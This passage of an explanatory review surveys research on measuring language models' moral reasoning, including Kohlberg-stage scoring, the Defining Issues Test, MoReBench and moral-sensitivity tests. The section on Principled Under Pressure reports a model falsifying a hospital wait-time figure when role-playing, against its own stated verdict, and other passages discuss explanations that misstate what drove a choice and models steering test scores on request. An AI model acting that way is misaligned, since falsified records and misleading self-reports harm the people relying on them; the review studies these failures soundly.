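Aryan Kasat, Smriti Singh and colleagues make this argument in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, the 2026 study that used model judges to assign answers to Kohlberg's stages. They call the suspected effect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that a model has learned the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning from training without the development that normally leads to such reasoning.

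They did not examine training data to see which answers the raters had preferred. The sorting study by Boom and colleagues indirectly supports this step, since its students ranked typical statements by sophistication in the same order as Kohlberg. If people find higher-stage arguments more sophisticated, those who rate chatbots probably prefer them too.

### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

Kasat and colleagues tested 13 models released before 2026, ranging from the small Ministral 8B to DeepSeek R1 and including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model responded in its own words to six well-known dilemmas: Heinz, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. One prompt only asked for a response, another told the model to reason step by step, and a third told it to answer as a moral philosopher. The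 researchers collected three answers for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt, or about 700 answers.

A model judge then gave each answer a stage, a confidence score and a short explanation. The table compares the results with the human distribution the researchers used as a reference.

| Stage | Models' answers | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
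| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86% of the models' answers and about 20% of the human reference. The average stage ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B, whose answers were all at Stage 5, to 6.00 for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, whose answers were all at Stage 6. Larger models tended to score slightly higher, but even Ministral 8B averaged 5.17.

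The type of prompt made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.15), and the researchers concluded that post-conventional reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out". That conclusion is too strong, because a study of 13 models could easily miss a real effect of the size observed. The average score rose from 5.20 with the plain prompt to 5.61 with the philosopher prompt, a larger gap than the one between the highest- and lowest-scoring dilemmas.

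Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The table puts 10% of all answers at Stage 4, but in a breakdown by model, only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout have any Stage 4 answers, about 11% each, which would be less than 2% of all answers. The researchers may have combined repeated answers differently in the two places. The main result holds either way, because at least 86% of the answers are in the top two stages in both versions.

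### The comparison with people

Kasat and colleagues credit the human distribution to the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, and to a "broader moral development literature" that they do not name. The Moral Machine was a website where people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. It collected more than 40 million of these judgements but not the reasons for them. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, so the Moral Machine cannot be the source of these percentages.

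The shape of the distribution is still believable, because Kohlberg's interviews found few post-conventional reasoners in any country. But Rest thought the interview missed many people who understood post-conventional ideas but could not put them into words. Language models rarely have this difficulty, so part of the gap between 86% and 20% may come from models being more articulate than people. This gives a sceptic a further reason to distrust the models' scores, but it also means that the gap cannot show whether the models understand the ideas they express.

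Kasat and colleagues give two incompatible ranges for the size of the gap, which they measure with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they overlap less. One range runs from about 0.20 to 0.76, while the other has every model above 0.60, with a mean of 0.71. The value of 0.20 is hard to reconcile with the breakdown by model, in which no model has more than about 11% of its answers below Stage 5.

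### What the judges respond to

If the model judges assign stages by vocabulary, the study has measured only vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge this risk, because the judges are chatbots with similar training and may rate the same phrases highly. No human checked the classifications. As evidence of reliability, the researchers report that three judges gave similar average stages of 5.42 (GPT-4), 5.47 (Claude Sonnet) and 5.35 (Llama-3). But similar averages do not show that the judges agree about individual answers. Two judges could disagree about every answer and still have the same average, if each gave Stage 5 to half the answers and Stage 6 to the other half.

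One result suggests that the judges respond to more than stock phrases. The researchers counted how many answers at each stage contained that stage's typical keywords. Nearly all Stage 6 answers did, but the share for Stage 5 ranged across models from 40% (GPT-4o) to 100%, so the judges gave Stage 5 to many answers that lacked its usual vocabulary. A more direct test would be to rewrite the same argument in plain and in lofty language and see whether its stage changes.

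The meaningless items in the Defining Issues Test provide a similar check, and the four chatbots from 2025 apparently never ranked them highly. This result rules out only the crudest kind of imitation, because the chatbots could still have learned which impressive phrases make sense.

### Consistency across dilemmas

Kasat and colleagues emphasize how little a model's stage changes from one dilemma to the next. They report an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model, call this "near-robotic", and contrast it with human correlations below 0.60, for which they name no source.

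An intraclass correlation compares the differences between subjects with the variation in repeated measurements of each subject. According to the paper's appendix, the subjects were the 13 models, and the repeated measurements came from the six dilemmas. The result is one number for the whole group, not one for each model. A high value means that the models differ from each other in the same way on every dilemma.

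The version of the statistic in the appendix ignores any change that all the models share, so a high correlation does not mean that each model stays at the same stage. Suppose one model reasons at Stage 4 about stolen food and Stage 5 about the trolley, while another reasons at Stage 5 about the food and Stage 6 about the trolley. The correlation would be a perfect 1, even though both models changed stage.

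Elsewhere, the paper gives a separate value for each model. One chart's caption names a different version of the statistic and describes the value for DeepSeek V3.1 as "notably low", although the main text reports values above 0.90 for every model. The statistic is undefined for Qwen3-32B because its answers were all at Stage 5 and so did not vary. It is therefore unclear what the researchers calculated.

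The simple averages are more useful. They range from 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley problem, so the models' stages did vary little. If a stage is a structured whole, as Kohlberg held, real moral reasoning should be consistent across dilemmas. We would expect more variation only on a view like Rest's. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence of imitation.

The researchers go further and argue that a system which gives identical outputs to different problems is not reasoning about them. But only the stage labels were nearly identical. The models almost always broke the rule at issue in the trolley, food and promise dilemmas, and almost always followed it in the doctor's case. So they responded to differences between the stories, and Stages 5 and 6 are broad enough to cover all of these responses.

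### Whether a model should develop as a person does

Kasat and colleagues expected a model that really reasons to show something like human development, with its stage rising with its size and settling near Stage 4, where they place most adults. They do not explain why a model should develop this way. Children meet moral problems one at a time over many years, whereas a model's training text can include playground quarrels, court judgments and moral philosophy all at once. A model with 8 billion parameters is also not a younger version of one with 235 billion. The Stage 4 standard would also class a human philosopher who always argued from principle as an imitator.

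A better test is to compare the same model before and after the training that supposedly teaches it moral rhetoric. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for 14 models, using versions trained only to predict text and versions with further training. The study looked inside the models for patterns corresponding to different moral concerns, such as fairness and loyalty, and found them in the models trained only to predict text. Further training strengthened some patterns and weakened others but did not create them. This is evidence against the idea that models have no moral concepts until alignment training teaches them moral language. However, the study did not measure Kohlberg's stages, so later training could still be what makes models talk like Stage 5 reasoners.

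Kasat and colleagues did not test a model trained only to predict text. They compared general chatbots with models tuned for coding or reasoning and found no significant overall difference in stage (p = 0.065). They cite Qwen3-30B Coder as a partial control because it had presumably received less training on moral questions, and they report that it used a sparser moral vocabulary and scored lower. But its average of 5.33 was in the middle of the 13 models, higher than GPT-4o (5.22) and Qwen3-32B (5.00), a general model of similar size from the same family. If a model with a sparse moral vocabulary can score in the middle, the judges must be rewarding more than vocabulary.

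They also concede that their evidence can't establish that training causes the effect, and that the argument may be circular because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble the goals of alignment training. A model that reasoned well about rights would get the same score as one that had only learned to talk about them.

### Reasons that do not match choices

The researchers use "moral decoupling" to describe a model giving Stage 5 or 6 reasons for a choice more typical of Stage 3 or 4. This evidence looks more promising because the conflict is within a single answer and does not depend on human norms. But reasons and choices mostly corresponded, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 across all the models, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). The largest mismatches came from GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and the smallest from DeepSeek R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B.

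It is hard to say which choices are lower-stage, because reasons at very different stages can support the same choice, as in the Heinz dilemma. Kasat and colleagues appear to have treated breaking a rule as the principled choice, since one of their charts labels rule-breaking actions "principled". By that standard, a doctor who tells a patient the truth out of respect for the patient's right to know has given a high-stage reason for a low-stage act, though few people would see a conflict between the two. Some of the reported decoupling may come from this way of coding choices.

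*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing what a model chooses with what it says is right. The study put 248 scenarios to each model twice, in separate conversations. In one, the model read about a person facing a decision, reasoned about it and named the option it considered right. In the other, it played that person and replied with only the letter of its choice. Every scenario also had a version without the pressure to do wrong.

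In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office. The average wait in the emergency room is 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, depends on reporting a wait under 30 minutes. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed the study's checks, it acted against its own judgment about one time in five, more often than it did without the pressure.

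Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same gap. The study detected no gap in Tulu 3, which Ai2 trained from the same underlying Llama weights, or in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B with its reasoning switched off. This is better evidence than Kasat and colleagues had that later training affects whether a model's moral statements and actions agree. It also shows that alignment training need not make them disagree. The models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

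Both models with a gap between their verdicts and their actions acted more in line with their verdicts when they first reasoned about what was at stake. But Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which obeying a written rule would harm an absent third party. In these scenarios, reasoning made OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to follow the rule and less likely to protect the person. In Kohlberg's terms, this looks more like Stage 4 than Stage 5.

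### Whether stated reasons produce the answers

A model can state a good reason that had no part in its decision. Kasat and colleagues cite two studies of this problem. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models' step-by-step explanations can misrepresent what led to their predictions. A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same problem in models trained to reason at length.

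For *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 short dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and put them to more than 50 models. In half the runs the model reasoned before choosing, and in the other half it chose and then explained its choice. A model judge sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, using a scheme called MoralLens. Eight kinds are consequentialist, meaning they appeal to outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and eight are deontological, meaning they appeal to duties, rights or fairness. The judge did well on a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, with an accuracy measure (F1) of 0.82 out of 1.

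They scored the mixture of reasons from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist):

| Order | Mixture of reasons | Chose the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first, then choice | 0.052 | 79% |
| Choice first, then reasons | 0.230 | 64% |

Models therefore give different kinds of reasons before and after a choice. Samway and colleagues describe the earlier reasoning in their abstract as favouring deontological principles, but an average of 0.052 is an almost even mixture of deontological and consequentialist reasoning. It is safer to say that explanations given afterwards lean further towards consequences.

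Models also saved the larger group more often when they reasoned before choosing, so writing out reasons affected their decisions. This is evidence against the view that a model's moral reasoning never influences its choices, but it does not show that the reasons a model states are the ones that led to its choice.

When models gave their reasons before choosing, each model's mix of reasons was also a better predictor of how often it saved the larger group. Samway and colleagues suggest that explanations given after the choice may mainly satisfy an expectation that the model will explain itself. Haidt said much the same about people. Samway and colleagues do not claim to have established causes. Their correlations compare different models, so they cannot show whether a reason led to the choice in any one answer.

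This matters for the Defining Issues Test because respondents choose a verdict before they rate and rank the considerations. A model taking the test in the usual order therefore resembles one that chooses an answer and then explains it. It may rank the items the same way if asked again, even if those considerations had no influence on its verdict.

Samway and colleagues also examined training on people's preferences between answers, comparing one model, Tülu 2 13B, with 12 versions that had received further training on different sets of preferences. The change in the mixture of reasons ranged from −0.05 to +0.24. Preference training therefore does not push every model towards the same moral style, and much depends on which preferences the developers use. This complicates the ventriloquism argument but does not refute it, since consequentialist and deontological reasons can both be post-conventional.

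Another way to study the link is to switch a model's reasoning on and off. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, did this with 100 scenarios and five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Switching reasoning on changed the models' verdicts in 1% to 9% of scenarios and the ethical theory they claimed to be using in 9% to 19%. The stated theory seems less stable than the verdict, but much of the difference may be noise. The models had six labels for theories and only two possible verdicts, and even when the prompt and settings stayed the same, the labels varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, compared with 0 to 7 for verdicts. Claude also used only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, so its test barely compared reasoning with no reasoning.

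The ethical theories a model uses can also shift within a single answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked three models to reason in four steps and had another model divide 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of the moves between steps. It most often received only about 35 points, so a fairly small change in how the scorer divided the points could produce a new leader. The frequent changes therefore don't necessarily mean that the models were reciting whatever moral language was readily available. The automated scorer rated most changes as poorly justified, while human annotators endorsed 94% of those they judged.

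In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues restricted six OpenAI models to one moral theory. When the models reasoned in steps, the restriction lowered their accuracy on moral questions with agreed answers from 60.8% to 53.4%. It changed the models' answers as well as their explanations, which suggests that mixing theories contributes to accuracy and is not only a habit of speech.

### Test material in the training data

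A model may also score well because its training data included the test, a problem researchers call contamination. The Heinz dilemma appears in many textbooks and teaching pages, often with a sample answer for each stage. Published papers explain how to score the Defining Issues Test and quote some of its items. A model trained on this material could recognise the story, recall a sample answer or work out which items earn points. Contamination is a narrower problem than moral ventriloquism, which could also affect answers to unpublished dilemmas.

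No one appears to have measured contamination for any stage test. The closest evidence comes from Jongwook Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. They tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality, values, moral concerns and dark traits such as narcissism. They checked whether the models could reproduce the questions, score the answers, and aim for a particular score on request.

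The results are less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests. Given only a questionnaire's name and an item number, models produced text with an average similarity of 0.31 to the real item. A plain definition of the trait the item measures scores 0.32, so the average model showed no sign of having memorised the wording. GPT-5 scored much higher, at 0.56, and could fill in a missing keyword for 79% of the items.

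Models knew far more about what the items measure, matching them to traits with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. This is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks, since anyone who understands English can guess that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" is about extraversion. Knowledge of the scoring rules is stronger evidence. GPT-5 gave the official score for each possible answer with almost no error. When told to produce a low, middling or high score, it missed the target by only 0.10 points on average, compared with about 1.7 points for random answers on a five-point scale. Han and colleagues show that advanced models can steer their scores when asked to, but not that they do so unasked.

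A respondent who knew which items are post-conventional could raise a DIT score in the same way. Writing new dilemmas helps, and Tanmay and colleagues wrote four of theirs partly for this reason. But a model may still know the scoring scheme and recognise a post-conventional item in an unfamiliar dilemma. Later models can also train on the new dilemmas once researchers publish them. *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios with grading criteria written by experts in moral philosophy, is designed to keep half of its scenarios private.

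## The view that models need tests of their own

The first two views disagree about how to interpret a model's score on a human stage test. A third group of researchers wants new tests instead, designed around the ways in which language models go wrong. Psychologists designed the human tests around the limits of human thinking, and models have different weaknesses.

### Moral performance and moral competence

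Julia Haas and ten colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published the most prominent statement of this view, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, in *Nature* in February 2026. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained the argument to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, whatever leads it to them. It is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that matter morally. Suppose two models advise a hospital on which of two patients should receive a kidney, and both name the right patient. One model picked her because she is sicker and the kidney is a better match, and the other because her name came first. They perform equally well on this case,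 but only the model that responded to the medical facts will still be right if someone swaps the names. Competence is therefore evidence that a model will go on performing well in cases nobody has tested. (*Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* uses the term in Lind's narrower sense, for a score on his test.)

Competence is hard to test partly because a model may imitate it. If the training data contains the test questions and the experts' answers, a correct answer shows very little. Haas and colleagues propose adversarial questions that no model has seen and that are hard to answer by guessing what people want to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes, in the news service's words, "his own half-brother". Few texts can have discussed such a family, so a model probably has no stock answer to repeat.

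Moral reasoning is also hard to test because many considerations bear on a single judgement, and their relevance depends on the situation. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party. Haas and colleagues suggest writing scenarios with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, and observing which replacements change the answer. A competent model's answer should change when the surprise party is added, but not when Monday is changed to Tuesday. A test needs both kinds of replacement, because a model that never changes its answer would pass a test that varied only irrelevant details. Haas and colleagues also suggest repeating each scenario in different wordings and formats, since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

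The last difficulty is that people in different cultures and areas of life hold different moral views, many of them defensible. Haas and colleagues suggest that addressing this may take a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures, and they do not think a clever test can solve it.

The Defining Issues Test (DIT) does poorly by these standards. The respondent reads one fixed version of each story, so the score cannot show whether the rankings would differ if the facts of the story changed. Tanmay and colleagues used 48 versions of each dilemma, but these differed only in the order of the options.

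The *Nature* paper proposes tests but reports no results. May told UAB Reporter that he does not believe current systems have moral competence, and that calling them moral experts "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for". Without such tests, it is also hard to show that they lack the capacity.

### Whether a higher stage is a better answer

The existence of several defensible moral views is a particular problem for a stage score, because the score gives credit for only some of them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper from March 2026, argue that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Researchers often deal with disagreement by taking a majority vote among annotators and treating the result as the correct answer. But a majority can be inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators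 consider the Heinz dilemma:

| | Heinz's wife has a right to the drug | If she has a right to it, he may steal it | He may steal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator B | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator holds a coherent view, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

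The P-score avoids this problem because it ignores verdicts. But it still scores reasons against an answer key, so it measures quality only if post-conventional reasons are better than the others.

Kohlberg thought the higher stages of moral reasoning were better, and his supporters can point out that someone who reasons only from existing law has no way to criticise an unjust law. Rest's broader definition of post-conventional reasoning makes this claim easier to accept, because utilitarians, Kantians and communitarians can all score highly under it.

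But people can also defend putting the law first with arguments that are open to debate. In the Prisoner dilemma, a neighbour recognises an escaped convict who has since led a good life. She might report him because she thinks private citizens should not decide which sentences count, an argument many political philosophers would accept. Someone else might report him just because the law says so. Both would probably rank the item about upholding the law first, and neither would earn any points for it. The scoring uses only the rankings, so it cannot distinguish between their reasons.

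Kohlberg drew on John Rawls for his highest stage, but Snoswell and colleagues draw on Rawls's later work. In 1993, Rawls argued that reasonable people in a free society will continue to disagree and need ways to cooperate anyway.

A defender of the DIT can reply that the P-score can describe which reasons a respondent prefers without measuring quality. On this reading, GPT-4's score of 55.68 in 2023 means that it gave a little over half of its ranking points to post-conventional items. That is true whether or not those items are better, and it is useful to know about a system that advises many people. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, August 2026) gives this reading some support. It classes Kohlberg's stages as descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe, rather than normative ethics, the study of which principles are correct and how they apply. Kohlberg, however, wanted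 his stages to be both descriptive and normative.

The descriptive reading is defensible, but it supports much weaker claims. On this reading, a rise in score from one model to the next is a change in preferences, not an improvement. "Graduate-student level" means only that a model and a group of graduate students gave similar weight to the same kind of item.

It also does not show whether a model can use the reasons it prefers. Kierans and colleagues separate two tasks that researchers often treat as one: predicting how the members of some population would judge a moral question, and deriving a judgement from a moral theory's principles and the relevant facts of the case. A model can do either without the other. Caring about harm, for example, does not settle what to do, because a utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone, while a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means even when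 doing so would reduce the total harm. Similarly, a model could rank an item about rights first in the Heinz dilemma but be unable to work out what a theory of rights implies for Heinz.

Snoswell and colleagues suggest testing whether a model is reasonable rather than whether it is right. A reasonable model would stay within an acceptable range of verdicts, justify them adequately and treat morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes would be understandable. This allows for disagreement, but someone has to decide where the acceptable range ends. A conservative Catholic and a secular liberal might have very different views of which verdicts on euthanasia are acceptable.

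### What earlier tests left out

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical abilities of language models. The number of papers doubled about every 14 months, from 2 in 2020 to 34 in 2024. A paper can appear in more than one row of this table.

| What the researchers did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Compared the model's judgements with a reference standard | 52 |
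| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested whether the model can weigh morally relevant features | 23 |
| Tested whether users can steer the model towards another moral outlook | 13 |
| Checked whether verdicts fell within reasonable bounds | 10 |
| Used an established psychological test | 7 |
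| Tested whether the model recognises that it needs more information | 3 |
| Checked whether the stated justification really grounded the verdict | 0 |

Tests designed for humans therefore make up a small part of this research. This seems to conflict with *Language Model Moral Competence*, a page from MINT Lab, the research group Kilov and Lazar belong to, which describes adapting psychological instruments as the dominant approach. The difference may lie in what was counted, since many researchers borrow a psychological theory without using its questionnaire. Either way, most of the survey's criticisms are of tests that compare verdicts, which the DIT does not do.

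Snoswell and colleagues object that researchers give models prepared cases in which nearly every detail matters. In real life, someone who needs moral advice may not know which details matter, and a system acting on its own has to pick them out of emails, records and conversations. Snoswell and colleagues call this ability moral sensitivity. They say that researchers who prepare the case do 99% of the work for the model and test it on the last 1%. In their assessment, only one of the 69 papers they surveyed gave models raw information to sort through. The objection applies to the DIT more than to almost any other test, because the DIT also lists the 12 considerations that might bear on the decision.

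### Finding the morally relevant features

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether this preparation makes models look better than they are. They compared people with six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both groups answered the same five questions about each scenario: which features matter morally, how much each one matters, why it matters, what the overall judgement should be and what further information would help.

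In the first experiment, the researchers took 12 scenarios from published collections. They recruited 22 people without philosophical training to answer them and kept the best answer to each scenario. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five questions. No model's answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any question, and those of four of the six models did significantly better at identifying the relevant features.

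The second experiment used 12 new scenarios based on unpublished stories. The researchers removed morally loaded words and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. They also recruited professional philosophers and used answers from nine of them. This time, no model identified the relevant features significantly better than the lay people, and three did significantly worse.

The differences are fairly small. The researchers report them in log-odds, which can be converted into the chance that a judge would prefer the model's answer to the lay answer. On identifying relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance fell from about 53% in the first experiment to 41% in the second. GPT-4o's was about 58% in the first experiment, and it did not differ significantly from the lay answers in the second. In the second experiment, no model differed significantly from people in explaining why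 features matter or in reaching a clear conclusion.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary test scenarios may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because several things changed at once. The new scenarios were noisier, absent from the training data, and about different events. The answers were also judged by a different group of people, most of whom lived in Britain instead of North America. Giving the models a clean and a noisy version of the same story would have isolated the effect of the noise.

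The human judges are another weak point. On average, 73% of them agreed with the majority about which answer was better. Nine people choosing at random would agree with their own majority about 64% of the time, so the judges often disagreed. They also rated the philosophers no higher than the lay people on any question. Philosophical training may not help with everyday dilemmas, or people without it may be unable to recognise when it does. The lay answers were also the best of four to six for each scenario, so the models look worse than they would in a comparison with a typical person.

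In July 2026, members of the same group published a larger test, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), and reached a more favourable conclusion. They wanted to avoid both human and model judges. A model judge needs moral sensitivity to recognise that another model has found the relevant features, and this is the ability the test is meant to measure. The researchers compare using model judges to having students mark each other's homework.

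Their solution is to measure stability. If irrelevant material is added to a story, a morally sensitive model should list the same relevant features as before. The test works as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 writes short scenarios covering 50 combinations of moral concerns, such as harm or betrayal, in four areas of life. The researchers keep a balanced set of 1,000.
2. They add noise to each scenario: an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history on another subject.
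3. The model under test lists every morally relevant feature it finds in the clean and the noisy versions.
4. A separate program turns each feature into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the two lists are. Higher scores mean closer meanings, up to a maximum of 1.

To interpret the scores, the researchers also measured the similarity between a model's answers to unrelated scenarios, which averaged 0.61. The similarity between answers to clean and noisy versions of the same scenario averaged between 0.80 and 0.86 for the eight models tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A much smaller model from 2024 scored around 0.61 or lower under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failure.

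But this standard is low, because a score above 0.61 shows only that a model's answers to two versions of one story are more alike than its answers to two different stories. Suppose a model finds ten features in the clean version, and the noise makes it miss the most important one. If the other nine still match at 0.86 and the missing one at 0.61, the average is 0.835, which is well within the range of the reported results. A stricter standard would be the similarity between two separate sets of answers to the same clean scenario.

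The noise did change how many features most models listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models divided up the same content differently, but acknowledge that real moral changes could be too fine for their measure to detect. They also point out that a model giving the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable.

The July results therefore do not overturn those from 2025. The earlier experiments compared the quality of models' and people's answers, while the later test measured only whether the answers stayed the same. A model could overlook the same feature in both versions and still get a high score. The later test also used models about a year newer, so some of the difference may be real progress.

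### Grading the reasoning against experts' criteria

*MoReBench* handles disagreement differently, by grading a model's reasoning and not its conclusion. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 grading criteria for its 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat a friend's unappetising meal. In others, an AI system has to act by itself, for example by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

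Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 (badly damages an answer) to +3 (essential). More than a third concern identifying the relevant considerations, and others cover clarity, logic, helpfulness and avoiding harm. A second expert reviewed each scenario's criteria. An answer that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones receives 100, and one that does the reverse receives 0. The main results are scores for the reasoning a model writes before its final response, although some companies release only a summary of that reasoning.

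The developers checked whether the criteria favour one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the average scores for the two sides, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. In this respect *MoReBench* deals with disagreement better than the DIT, which never gives credit for a good argument from law or loyalty. A further 150 examples test whether models can reason within each of five moral theories. The models did better with some theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, than with others.

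*MoReBench* concluded that current models have serious gaps in moral reasoning, and that neither their size nor their scores in mathematics and science predict how well they do. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar used the same data to argue that the low scores were partly due to the criteria.

They first had models write criteria for 100 of the cases, as the experts had done. Lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' lists, while ordinary moral analyses by the same models covered 68% to 72%. Lists from four small models covered 81% to 86%. The old Mistral 7B scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (85.7% against 83.6%), which suggests that the task is too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. Another useful comparison would be how much of one philosopher's list a second philosopher would cover independently.

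Zhu and Lazar then counted the points that only one side made. Across 11 models and 100 cases, 5,748 came from the models and 2,542 from the experts, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. But most of the models' extra points were about how to conduct the analysis, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or admitting uncertainty. For points about consequences, duties and roles, the counts were almost equal, with 1,448 from the models and 1,330 from the experts.

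Their most striking result came from rewriting the criteria. *MoReBench* had told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the public criteria broke this rule, often because they required a particular line of argument. It proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. Under the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although their answers had not changed.

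Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than *MoReBench* suggested. They limit this conclusion to structured dilemmas and explicit analysis, and do not claim that models reach their judgements for the right reasons. An equally plausible explanation for the high scores is that the new criteria are too lenient. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on them, almost as high as Claude Opus 4.6 with 90.2. The experts who tested the original criteria had written some deliberately weak arguments. Grading these by the new criteria would show whether bad reasoning still scores low.

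A comparison with humans could help settle the matter, but the only one available is hard to interpret. The experts' strong arguments scored 0.53 to 0.55 on the original criteria. If this means 53 to 55 out of 100, the models did much better than the experts. However, the formula printed in *MoReBench* gives scores from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.53 corresponds to about 76 out of 100, slightly above most of the models. The experts also wrote only about 500 words, and longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria.

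*MoReBench* corrects for length in a separate, harder score, which is a model's average score times 1,000, divided by the average number of characters in its answers. A model that averages 80 with answers of 4,000 characters would receive 20. Kierans and colleagues object that this rewards models for showing less of their reasoning. They also argue that the criteria cannot distinguish a model that misunderstands a moral principle from one that understands it but applies it badly.

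### What is lost and what carries over

Replacing human tests means giving up the DIT's large record of human scores. The new tests have much smaller comparison groups: 22 lay people and nine philosophers for the scenarios about finding relevant features, and 11 experts for *MoReBench*.

Scores on the new tests are also hard to compare. Kierans and colleagues note that researchers testing models on moral theories each write their own set of principles, so a model may do well on one version of consequentialism and badly on another. They want philosophers to agree on shared descriptions of what each theory implies and to build test data from them. That would help, but Kantians have argued for two centuries about what Kant's principles imply for lying, and an agreed description would have to take sides or leave such cases out.

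The new tests do not remove the need for a judge either. *MoReBench* uses GPT-oss-120b as its judge because a trial cost $1.91, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5. In its worst category, GPT-oss-120b scored 0.76 for agreement with a human expert, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scoring a DIT form, by contrast, takes only arithmetic. The July 2026 test has no model judge, but models wrote its scenarios and a model measures the similarity between answers.

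Someone's moral views still determine what counts as a good answer. About 83% of the *MoReBench* experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada, so critics who find Kohlberg's scheme too Western can make the same complaint about it. One group of criteria penalises advice that is illegal or harmful, so a model that told Heinz to steal the drug could lose points whatever reasons it gave, while the DIT would not score the verdict.

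Snoswell and colleagues hope that researchers will use collections of good moral reasoning to train models as well as to test them. This could bring back the problem of imitation. A model trained this way might reason better, or it might learn to produce what moral philosophers like to read, and a test built from the same material could not show which had happened.

Zhu and Lazar recommend that future studies give people and models the same analysis tasks, which would restore some of the comparison with humans. Even this is becoming harder, because researchers usually recruit participants online, and Kilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models had helped produce up to 45% of the survey answers.

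## Does the score hold when only the presentation changes?

Psychologists treat a stage of moral reasoning as a lasting feature of how someone thinks. If reordering the items on a form changed a person's score from post-conventional to conventional, both results would be in doubt. A language model's score is likewise informative only if it holds under changes with no moral meaning, such as new labels on the options, a different order or different punctuation.

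A score that shifts when only the presentation changes would support the view that models have only learned moral language. A stable score would not refute that view, because a habit of speech can also be stable. Kasat and colleagues even treated consistency across dilemmas as a sign of imitation. But the facts differ between dilemmas, so some change in reasoning may be appropriate, whereas relabeling "Case 1" as "(A)" changes none of the facts. Researchers who want new tests for models, such as Haas and colleagues, would include changes in presentation like this one.

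### Labels, order and wording

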